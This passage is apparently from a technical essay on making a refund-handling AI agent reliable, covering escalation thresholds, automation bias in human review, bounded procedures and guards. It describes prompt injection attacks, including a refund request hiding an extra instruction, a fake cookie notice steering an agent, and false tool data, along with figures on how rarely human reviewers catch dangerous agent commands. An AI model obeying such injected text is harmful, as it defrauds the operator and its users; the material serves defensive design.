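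There is little evidence on how retrying compares with replanning. Yan and colleagues compared repeating the failed step, restarting the whole problem, and restarting from the step that seemed to have caused the failure. On questions that needed facts from several articles, restarting from the suspected cause scored 76.5, compared with 74.9 for restarting the whole problem and 74.4 for repeating the failed step. On school mathematics, it did slightly worse than both. In a separate count, restarting from the suspected cause fixed only nine of 23 failed attempts, and allowing four repairs instead of one hardly changed the results. Restarting these problems also uses only extra tokens, whereas restarting a refund procedure can issue the refund twice.

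Asking the customer questions takes up the customer's time. In one set of telephone-company tests, conversations with Vatsa and Eiers' controller averaged 31.5 customer messages, compared with 28.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 alone, because the controller asked for one check at a time. The shop should ask only for what it can't look up, and put related questions in one message.

The gate can choose among the four responses by asking these questions in order:

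1. Might an action have taken effect without the shop knowing? If so, query its status. If the status remains unclear, stop.
2. Is the fault temporary, and is the step safe to repeat? If so, retry it once or twice.
3. Does only the customer know the missing fact? If so, ask.
4. Can the agent get every fact it needs, and does it have permission to act on them? If so, let it replan from the last step that is still valid.
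5. Otherwise, stop.

The shop has to settle the first question before it tries the other responses, because they assume that it knows the state of the run. If the kettle payment is still pending after two status queries, the run stops. A safe stop blocks any further payment on the order, saves the record and tells the customer that the shop is checking the refund. The message shouldn't say that the money is on its way.

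## When does handing a case to a human help?

Handing a case to a human helps when the person is likely enough to correct a mistake to justify the cost of the review. So far, we have assumed that the refund shop's reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they get 95% of cases right. Each review then costs $4 plus an expected 0.05 × $40 = $2 in wrong refunds, or $6 in total. The gate should now escalate when

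6 < 40 × (1 − p), or p < 0.85

The threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85 (0.95 − 0.10). In general, it equals the reviewer's accuracy minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, so it can never exceed the reviewer's accuracy, however expensive a mistake is. For a television on which a mistake costs $400, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.94.

Reviewer errors also lower the agent accuracy below which a human is cheaper than the deliberating agent, from about 0.91 to about 0.86. The late parcel with no policy still goes to a person, because that costs $6 and the agent would cost $8.50.

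The accuracy in this formula must be measured on the requests that the gate escalates, which are usually harder than average. If reviewers are right 99% of the time on ordinary refunds but only 80% of the time on escalated ones, a review really costs $12 and the threshold is 0.70.

### When there are too many cases to review

Escalating 10% of the shop's requests takes five hours of review a day. One person can do that in an eight-hour shift, but cases don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the share of the shift spent reviewing. At 100 cases a day, the wait is about five minutes. At 152 cases, u is 0.95 and the wait is 57 minutes. Above 160 cases, the backlog keeps growing.

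Suppose returns after Christmas push escalations to 240 a day. The reviewer could keep up by spending two minutes on each case instead of three, but let's assume this cuts accuracy from 95% to 85%. The shop would then pay $640 for the reviewer's day and lose $1,440 to 36 wrong refunds, a total of $2,080.

It would do better to review only the 160 riskiest cases at the normal pace, which would cost $960, including the reviewer's mistakes. If the plan handles the other 80 and is right 80% of the time, those cases add $640, for a total of $1,600. Sending those 80 to a deliberating agent that is right 90% of the time would reduce the total to $1,320. A gate with a limited number of reviewers should therefore lower its threshold when the queue grows, or use another fallback, before the reviewers start to rush.

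### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

People tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. Recent experiments suggest that this bias can reduce the accuracy of human review of agents to well below 95%.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The shop therefore can't rely on reviewers to know when they have checked a refund badly.

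Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Rushing may have caused some of the misses, but fixing a mistake also takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that rushing was a cause.

Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds for refunds, reviewers will be least alert when the plan is most reliable, because they will see long runs of correct proposals.

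Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test with worse results. The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, which asked them to approve each command. Partway through, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

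An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and people caught only six of those, so adding a person would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic sells this automatic check. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, so real users may be more careful. Still, the test shows that a second reviewer can add very little, even when the first one makes mistakes.

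Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If the refund plan is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of its refunds. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

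Experienced users seem to replace some approvals with watching for trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

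Another group first wrote rules telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that had to approve every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, participants had personally approved 133. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since participants may have welcomed the extra help. But an "ask" rule protects the shop only if the person asked sometimes refuses for the right reason.

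We can use these results to recalculate the shop's threshold. The figure of 0.85 assumed that reviewers are equally accurate whatever the plan proposes. If they only check its proposals, what matters is the share of wrong ones they stop, which we'll call c. Assuming they never stop a correct refund, a review saves an expected $40 × (1 − p) × c. That is more than its $4 cost when

p < 1 − 0.10/c

| Reviewers | Wrong proposals stopped | Review pays below a confidence of |
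|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 100% | 0.90 |
| People approving every action, Yan | 59.6% | 0.83 |
| Programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 0.75 |
| Paid testers, Anthropic | 13.6% | 0.26 |

None of these people were reviewing refunds, so the shop needs to measure its own catch rate. It can add refunds it knows are wrong to the review queue, with the payment disabled, and count how many the reviewers stop. About 100 would measure the rate to within ten percentage points. The shop should also count how many correct refunds reviewers refuse. If reviewers stopped 59.6% of wrong proposals but also refused 6% of correct ones, and each wrong refusal also cost $40, reviews would pay for themselves only below a confidence of about 0.76.

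### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold escalates the requests that the plan finds hardest, but people may find the same requests hard. A method called learning to defer also predicts how likely the person is to be right, and hands over a case only if the person's advantage is worth the cost. For the shop, that means escalating when

reviewer's chance of being right − plan's chance of being right > 4/40 = 0.10

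In these invented cases, the two rules disagree about two of the three requests:

| Request | Plan right | Reviewer right | Cost of plan | Cost of reviewer | Threshold of 0.85 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel with no policy | 0.50 | 0.95 | $20.00 | $6.00 | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Several overlapping discounts | 0.80 | 0.82 | $8.00 | $11.20 | Reviewer | Plan |
| Photo of a damaged item | 0.88 | 0.99 | $4.80 | $4.40 | Plan | Reviewer |

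The overlapping discounts are hard to calculate, and a reviewer is nearly as likely as the plan to get them wrong. A person can easily judge the photo, so a review is worthwhile even though the plan's confidence is above the threshold.

To learn this rule, the shop needs past requests for which it knows the plan's decision, a reviewer's decision and the right answer. It can train one model to predict when the plan is right and another to predict when the reviewer is. Alternatively, it can train a single model both to decide requests and to choose which ones to defer, so that training focuses on the cases the model will keep. Either way, reviewers must decide some requests that the gate would normally run automatically, or the shop will have no evidence of how well reviewers handle them.

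The predictions may need to vary by reviewer as well as by request. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden mistakes, depending on the task. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. If refund reviewers differ this much, it may be best to send a difficult case to a particular person.

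Combining people with AI doesn't automatically improve decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which such teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Learning to defer is meant to avoid this by predicting whether the person or the AI will do better on each case and assigning it accordingly. But those predictions become outdated if reviewers change how they work, for example by rushing when the queue is long.

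### Handing over too soon

Agents can also escalate cases that they could have solved. In most of its failures in Vatsa and Eiers's telephone-company tests, Qwen3.8-27B transferred the customer to a human while useful checks remained: 49 of 62 failures in one test, 76 of 83 in another and 73 of 81 in a third. When their controller chose the routine moves, the same model solved 69 of the 73 cases it had transferred too early in the third test.

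In the second test, extended reasoning raised the number of tasks the model solved from 31 to 62 out of 114, but using the controller without extended reasoning raised it to 102. Giving the model a checklist of the remaining steps raised its score from 31 to 69. The model could do most of the checks but often stopped before finishing them.

The benchmark counts such a transfer as a failure. In a real company, a person would probably solve many of these cases, so the main loss would be that person's time. Suppose 30 of the refund shop's 100 daily escalations need only a question to the customer or another order lookup. Sending these to reviewers would cost the shop $180 a day, including the cost of reviewers' mistakes, and take up an hour and a half that reviewers could have spent on harder cases.

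The gate should therefore hand a case to a human only when no safe step, such as a lookup or a question, could settle it. The exceptions are when a customer asks for a person, and when further attempts could do harm, as in cases of suspected fraud.

### Where to put the person

The shop can involve people before a payment, after it, or only when something goes wrong.

| Kind of oversight | Cost to the shop | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
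|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund | $4,000 and 50 hours a day | Any mistake the reviewer notices | Attention fades because nearly every refund is correct |
| Review the least certain 10% | $400 and five hours a day | Mistakes that the plan is unsure about | Confident mistakes go through |
| Check 50 refunds a day afterwards | $200 and 2.5 hours a day | Repeats of a mistake, once someone finds it | The money has already gone |
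| Stop the plan for all requests | Little until someone uses it | Further losses from a widespread fault | Someone has to notice the fault |

If the plan gets only 2% of refunds wrong, having a person approve every refund would cost five times as much as it could save. Approval is more useful at a few fixed points where a mistake would be expensive. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system that plans factory production. A language model can suggest changes to the description of what the machines can do, but a person has to approve each change before the system uses it. The approval points are part of a fixed workflow, so the model can't skip them.

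Fixed approvals can be combined with confidence thresholds. For drug manufacturing, Rombach and colleagues propose basing each step's normal level of oversight on its risk. An agent could draft an incident summary by itself, but a person would have to confirm a severity rating that triggers a report to the authorities. If the agent is unusually uncertain, the case goes to a person however risky the step is. Similarly, the shop could require approval for refunds above $400 and review smaller ones only when the agent's confidence is low.

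Checking refunds after payment catches some of the confident mistakes that a review of uncertain cases misses. If the shop picks the refunds at random, these checks also help it notice when its error rate changes.

Being able to halt the plan is little use for a single refund, since all five steps may finish before anyone can react. It matters when the same fault affects many requests. If a faulty update to the price records made every refund wrong, the shop would lose about $1,700 an hour, so stopping the plan three hours sooner would save about $5,000.

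### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer can improve on the plan only by knowing something the plan didn't use or by judging the same facts better. If the screen shows only "Eligible, refund $38" and an approve button, the reviewer has little information for judging the case.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking at its outputs alone. Showing them every step doesn't solve the problem either. In three studies of 12 people each, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested ways of presenting a web-browsing agent's work. With the standard display of steps and summaries, participants found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small but important mistakes. One person's food order was wrong because they believed the log, which listed three added items when the shopping cart contained only two of them.

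The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, even though the agent had carried out a step badly. A summary that compared the answer with the requirements of the task worked best.

In the last study, a new display listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error than with the old display. The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Still, a shop that chose its review screen by speed or reviewers' confidence could easily end up with one that doesn't reduce mistakes.

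For the split payment, the reviewer needs the customer's message and the same record of the run that a deliberating agent would get, along with:

- the payment company's own record of how much came from the card and how much from the gift card
- the reason for escalating, which is that no past run contains a split payment
- any assumption that the plan had to make
- what each possible decision would do

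The payment company's record is the most valuable of these because it can show that the order record is wrong. The shop could also ask reviewers to work out the amount before they see the plan's figure. This makes it harder for them to approve without thinking, but it takes longer, so the shop should test whether it catches enough extra mistakes to justify the time.

### What companies do and what the law requires

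Few published workflows include human approval. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) studied 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting language models to other software. In 167 of them (2.78%), a person had to approve the model's output before it led to an external action, such as sending an email or updating a database. In 26.52%, the output led directly to an action, and in 41.80% it first passed through automatic logic, such as a condition or a format check. Most of the others had no detected path from the model to an external action. About 4% of the workflows with such a path included human approval.

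People shared these templates, often as examples, so companies may add approvals before using them. The study could also miss reviews that happen outside the workflow, such as when someone reads a saved draft before sending it. On the other hand, it counted a workflow as human-controlled if even one path had an approval.

One of the templates sends an approval request by Slack or email, publishes the content if the reviewer approves, and forwards the request to a manager if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. The refund gate needs a similar rule for unanswered requests, because treating silence as approval would let refunds through unchecked whenever the queue was long.

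In the European Union, the AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or places it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

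Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

These measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and use. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers. But for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

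The 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. An ordinary refund procedure probably falls into neither group, but a similar gate that screened job applicants could be covered.

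The law explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to make it possible for people to be aware of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness may not be enough, since participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden mistakes even though they had been told that the automatic checks were incomplete. Measuring how many known mistakes reviewers catch would give a provider better evidence that oversight is effective.

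## How far does a bounded procedure limit failure?

People miss too many of an agent's mistakes to be the only safeguard, so the operator also has to limit what the plan can do. Vatsa and Eiers call a procedure bounded if somebody can list its possible moves and the system can read the facts that its decisions depend on. They warn that a bounded procedure can still be large. An airline that rebooks thousands of passengers after a storm faces a huge number of combinations of seats, delays and connections, but the procedure is bounded because the airline can list what it may offer each passenger and look up every seat.

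Even a small task can be unbounded. Replying to an angry customer takes one step, but nobody can list all the possible replies. When a customer claims that a parcel never arrived, the shop can only pay or decline, but no record shows whether the customer is telling the truth. The shop can make that decision bounded by basing it on something it can check, such as whether the carrier has a signature, and accepting that it will sometimes be wrong.

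The refund procedure is mostly bounded because the shop can list its five steps and fallbacks, and the order record holds nearly every fact they need. The split payment fell outside the bounds because the plan had no action for it, even though the payment record showed exactly what had happened. The late parcel fell outside them because no rule linked the facts to an action.

### Limiting the situations, the moves and the harm

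A shop can limit when a plan runs, what it does and how much damage each action can cause. These limits stop different mistakes.

| What the shop limits | Example for refunds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The situations in which the plan may run | One matching order, paid entirely by card, with no earlier refund | The system misreads the request or the record |
| The moves it may make | The five steps in order, with refunds only to the card that paid | The plan makes the wrong permitted move |
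| The harm a move can do | No refund above $400 or above what the customer paid | Many small refunds are wrong |

Makers of automated vehicles specify the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed a driving feature. Engineers call these conditions the feature's operational design domain. When the vehicle is about to leave these conditions, it alerts the driver to take over or, if it doesn't rely on a driver, brings itself to a safe stop. Some conditions are much easier to check than others. A map shows whether the car is on an approved road, but the car has to detect heavy rain with its own sensors. Similarly, the shop can read the payment method from a record, but has to interpret a photo to decide whether a kettle arrived cracked.

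The laboratory agent in *HERA* (2026), which measures quantum devices, is limited both in the situations where it can run and in the harm it can do. Before it runs by itself, it checks the equipment against a list of conditions, including that the magnet is at zero field. If it then requests a setting outside the device's limits, the software raises an error before any hardware moves. The agent never changes those limits. The shop should likewise put its refund cap in the payment tool, so that a faulty plan can't get around it.

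A $400 cap on each refund doesn't stop a mistake that turns a $38 refund into $380, but a rule that refunds can't exceed what the customer paid does. That rule also blocks a second full refund after a timeout, if the tool counts pending payments. Neither rule limits the number of mistakes. If a fault led the plan to pay 1,000 undeserved refunds of $40, each would be within both limits and the shop would lose $40,000.

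Companies that run agents commonly use such limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval can make its own choices within each task, but it always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks.

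Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it kept that agent in an isolated test environment. Other teams limited harm by letting agents read systems but not change them. For example, an agent that investigated faults could write a bug report but left the repair to an engineer.

Pan and colleagues collected these answers between April and November 2025, mostly through their professional networks, so the percentages may not represent agents today. Because 93% of the agents served people directly, an "intervention" may just be a user's next message. The survey shows that companies choose limits, but it doesn't show how many failures those limits prevent.

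### Solving the recurring decisions once

Vatsa and Eiers's telephone-company study provides a more direct test. They call their system a Bellman language model, and they built it in four steps:

1. **Read.** Simple text rules turn each past conversation into a series of states. A state holds the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix (such as a locked SIM card) and the next check to make.
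2. **Estimate.** The system counts how often each fault occurred and how many customer messages each check took.
3. **Solve.** A standard algorithm finds the move with the lowest expected total cost in each state.
4. **Run.** A controller sends that move whenever the state determines its content. It gives every other turn, including any turn in a state it has never met, to the language model.

The name comes from Richard Bellman's equation for the best move in a state:

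V(s) = the minimum over moves a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

V(s) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state s. Making move a costs c(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it leads to state s′. For the request about "the blue one", suppose asking a question costs the shop $0.10 and the cheapest way to finish after the customer answers costs an expected $2.50. Asking then costs $2.60 in total, compared with $6 for a reviewer and $18 for paying on a guess. A solver makes this comparison for every state before any customer writes in.

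In the telephone study, the solving step was little more than a sort. Within each stage of the company's troubleshooting guide, the controller first made the check most likely to find a fault per customer message. Vatsa and Eiers illustrate this with eight past cases, some of which had several faults:

| Possible fault | Cases with this fault | Messages needed | Chance per message |
|---|---|---|---|
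| Roaming is off while the customer is abroad | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode is on | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The phone is set to 2G only | 4 of 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

Checking in this order takes 21 messages over the eight cases. The other five orders take between 22 and 30.

The real controller had 14 checks, which allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of completed checks. But a controller that follows a fixed order only has to track which check comes next, so the training conversations contained only 69 states. The last 179 of those conversations added no new states, so by the rule of three at most about 1.7% of similar conversations should reach one. In the tests, only 2 of 965 conversations did, whereas 518 contained a combination of completed checks that had never occurred in training.

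The set of states is less complete for agents that behave differently from those in the training data. When Qwen3.8-27B used extended reasoning and a written checklist, 24 of 114 conversations reached an unseen state.

The next table shows how many tasks each system solved, with the average number of model calls per conversation in parentheses. Vatsa and Eiers froze each version of the controller before drawing its test tasks at random, then fixed common failures in the next version.

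| Test | Qwen alone | Qwen with controller | Opus 5.5 alone | Opus 5.5 with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 114 tasks | 52 (17.9) | 94 (4.2) | 111 (15.6) | 114 (0.43) |
| Second, 114 tasks | 31 (18.4) | 102 (4.9) | 111 (17.0) | 113 (0.61) |
| Third, 114 tasks | 33 (20.9) | 109 (1.5) | 110 (16.9) | 112 (0.25) |

Most of the gain came from making every relevant check rather than from finding a good order for them. On the second test, Qwen with the controller solved 102 tasks using the computed order, 103 using the guide's order and 97 using a random one. Without a language model, the controller solved 90. When paired with Qwen, the controller mainly prevented needless hand-offs to a person. The refund shop already has a fixed order of steps, so it could probably get much of this benefit without solving equations.

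Putting the order of checks and the wording of every message in Qwen's prompt improved its accuracy but didn't reduce the number of calls. It solved 99 tasks on the second test and made 19.4 calls per conversation. Vatsa and Eiers also trained Qwen on successful conversations by Opus, after which it solved 100 tasks on the third test, with 17.6 calls per conversation.

The method helped much less on repairs to SymPy, an algebra program, where the controller could decide only 15 to 22% of the agent's turns, mostly to rerun an existing test. The best controller version solved the problem in 19 of 63 runs and the agent alone in 14, a difference that could be due to chance. A simple rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test also solved 19. In stock ordering, by contrast, the whole task consists of decisions, and a controller that never called a model scored 0.625 on a benchmark where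 the best published method had scored 0.538.

The test closest to the refund shop, on online retail, showed no gain from the controller. The agent alone succeeded in 66 of 80 attempts, and three versions of the controller succeeded in 61 to 66. The agent already solved most tasks, and the controller left it to match items and payment methods. The shop's awkward requests also go wrong in that matching, so a controller that handles only the routine steps may save the shop money without preventing many mistakes.

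### A new fault in a familiar state

Two further telephone tests used only tasks with a type of fault that did not appear in training. In the first, Qwen solved 22 of 60 tasks alone and 42 with the controller. In the second, which used the latest controller and had Opus play the customer, Qwen succeeded in 67% of 180 attempts alone and 98% with the controller. There was less than one model call per conversation with the controller, compared with 19 without it.

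The controller could handle new faults because the human-written troubleshooting guide already listed the check that would find each one, not because a learned plan can handle the unknown. It had those checks too, and put them at the end of its list because their faults had never occurred. Its state recorded which check came next, not which fault the phone had, so a customer with a new fault passed through familiar states and got further down the list.

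If the guide had lacked the check, the states would have looked just as familiar, and the controller would probably have worked through its whole list before anything showed that it couldn't handle the case. The study didn't test this, so its result depends partly on the people who wrote the guide. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, also found that the source of a procedure matters. With procedures written by people, models with 20 and 70 billion parameters could beat a 120-billion-parameter model that had no procedure. Procedures written by a language model helped less.

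Suppose the refund shop's policy allows a refund at any time for an item under a safety recall, but nobody has ever asked for one. If the eligibility check includes the recall list, the plan will handle the first recalled heater correctly. If it doesn't, the plan will decline the request because the customer bought the heater two months ago, and the run will look like any other refusal of an old order.

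For the same reason, a stable number of states doesn't prove that the states contain enough information. If the shop left out the payment method, every split payment would look like a card payment, and new states would stop appearing even sooner. Vatsa and Eiers prove that if the expected cost of each move differs by at most ε between any two cases in the same state, grouping them adds at most 2ε per decision. When the cases differ by no more than $0.50, the shop loses at most $1 per decision. But issuing the usual refund could cost $40 more for a split payment than for a card payment, which would raise the limit to $80, too high to be useful. Vatsa and Eiers suggest splitting a state whenever its cases keep needing different moves.

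### Checking every call against the manual

A fixed list of moves isn't enough when some moves are safe only after others, such as a refund after an eligibility check. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) takes these ordering requirements from a company's written manual and enforces them with a procedural shield, a program that examines each tool call before it runs.

To build the shield, one language model translates the manual into formal rules. Another writes example runs and labels each as allowed or forbidden. A program compares the rules with the labels, and the models revise them until they agree or reach a limit on the number of attempts. The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. For refunds, one rule would be:

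¬refund(x) W eligibility_checked(x)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and W means "until, if ever", so the shop must not refund order x until it has checked that order's eligibility. Because the rule names the order, checking the kettle doesn't permit a refund for the blue item. Another rule can require a confirmation before the run ends, and separate constraints can restrict a call's inputs, such as the amount.

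When the agent proposes a call, the shield checks whether the run could still finish without breaking a rule. If not, it blocks the call and returns a message with the rule that applies and what the agent could do next. For example, if the agent tried to pay before checking eligibility, the message would name the missing check. The shield also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step remains. With an open model, it can set the probability of a forbidden tool's name to zero as the model generates the call.

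Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. These are their results for two commercial models in three of the test domains:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

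Other guards helped less, often because they blocked a call without suggesting an alternative and the agent kept repeating the blocked call. Even with MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one of its five runs on 60% of retail tasks. These are small models, and a stronger one might gain less from a guard.

The shield depends on an accurate translation of the manual into rules. Agreement with the example runs is some evidence that the rules are right, but it doesn't prove that they cover every requirement, and compliance fell when a weaker model did the translation. At run time, a language model also converts written requests and some tool results into labels, and it can make mistakes. MENTOR checks tool calls but not conversation, so it could block an improper refund while the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

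### Fixing the steps before reading untrusted text

A customer might add an instruction to her refund request telling the agent to refund her last ten orders as well, and the agent might obey. This attack is called prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

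In the plan-then-execute design, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. A learned plan that runs as ordinary code does this automatically, because its steps come from earlier runs. In another design, the planning model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text without access to tools, and its answers go into variables that the planning model can pass on without seeing their contents.

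CaMeL, a system built on this idea, writes a complete program from the user's request before reading any other data. It then tracks where each value came from and restricts where the program may send it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking and similar applications. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The testers had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, which may explain part of the gap.

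The loss is likely to be greater on less predictable work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. The new tasks also contain useful instructions from outside sources, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an agent without defences, because it depended on its initial plan.

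A planner can compensate by writing a branch for every situation it expects. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models running without this protection.

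Refunds suit fixed steps much better, because the tools return structured records and the procedure needs few branches. But the shop loses the protection of fixed steps whenever it falls back on an ordinary deliberating agent. An attacker could try to reach that agent by writing a request strange enough for the gate to refuse. The payment tool's limits therefore have to apply to the agent as well as to the plan.

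Fixing a plan's steps also leaves the values passed between them open to attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injected instruction can't add a call to a fixed plan, but it can produce a wrong answer that the plan then uses. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured this with false data disguised as genuine tool results. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL's fixed steps alone. Adding ordinary rules on where data could go reduced this only to 23.1%. A stricter version that also tracked how data influenced the choice of branch stopped every attack, but writing complete rules for real systems is much harder.

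False information can also affect which branch a plan takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, they hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. In the shop, a customer could falsely claim that the carrier has confirmed her parcel is lost. If a model chooses the branch based on her message, the plan will take a permitted branch that pays her. The plan should instead check the carrier's record, which she can't edit.

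### Failures inside the bounds

A bounded procedure can refuse an unfamiliar case only if the system recognizes it as unfamiliar. The text rules in Vatsa and Eiers's controller identified the kind of problem correctly in 1,717 of 1,721 training conversations. They were less reliable at detecting whether the problem was fixed, with 95.7% of turns correct, and most of the errors were failures classified as fixes. After such an error, the controller continues because the case appears to be in a familiar state. If a customer writes that her parcel "didn't turn up until yesterday" and the system records that it didn't turn up, the plan will follow the wrong branch without signaling a problem. A change in the format of a tool's results can cause the same kind of error.

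The shop's system can also choose the wrong procedure at the start. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a cracked kettle, but the system matches her request to the refund plan. The plan finds the right order, confirms that it is eligible and refunds the correct amount, $38. It follows every rule in the refund manual, but the customer wanted a replacement. A shield built from that manual can't detect the mistake, because the manual has no rule for checking whether she asked for a refund. The system has to confirm what she wants before the plan starts.

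Other harm comes from actions the rules allow. The guard in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) blocks an action if its target came from untrusted data and doesn't belong to the task. In its test on AgentDojo, 18% of the injected instructions led to calls in which every value was legitimate, so the guard had nothing to block. Similarly, a customer who dropped her own kettle can ask for a refund to her own card. The order is real, the amount is correct and the refund is under the cap.

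Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests fall outside the plan's bounds, and the plan would get all of them wrong, along with 2% of the other 950. Without limits, at $40 per mistake, the shop would lose $2,000 a day on the unusual requests and $760 on the ordinary ones. Now suppose a check before the run sends 45 of the 50 to reviewers at $6 each, including the cost of reviewers' mistakes. The daily total falls from $2,760 to $1,230: $270 for reviews, $200 for the five requests the check missed, and the same $760 for ordinary requests. Better entry conditions could save at most another $170, because reviewing the last five would cost $30, so the shop would have more to gain from finding mistakes among the ordinary requests.

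## What happens when tools or required steps change?

The refund plan and its limits fit the shop as it was when the plan was new. Later, the payment company may update its software, the shop may adopt a new rule, or different customers may start writing in. The plan will keep running the same five steps, and some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. Here are four invented ones:

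| Change | What the plan does | Does confidence move? | What would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment tool renames its "amount" field "refund_amount" | Sends the old name, which the tool rejects or ignores | Not before the call | A comparison with the tool's current definition |
| The "amount" field now counts cents instead of dollars | Sends 38 and refunds 38 cents | No | Reading back the payment record |
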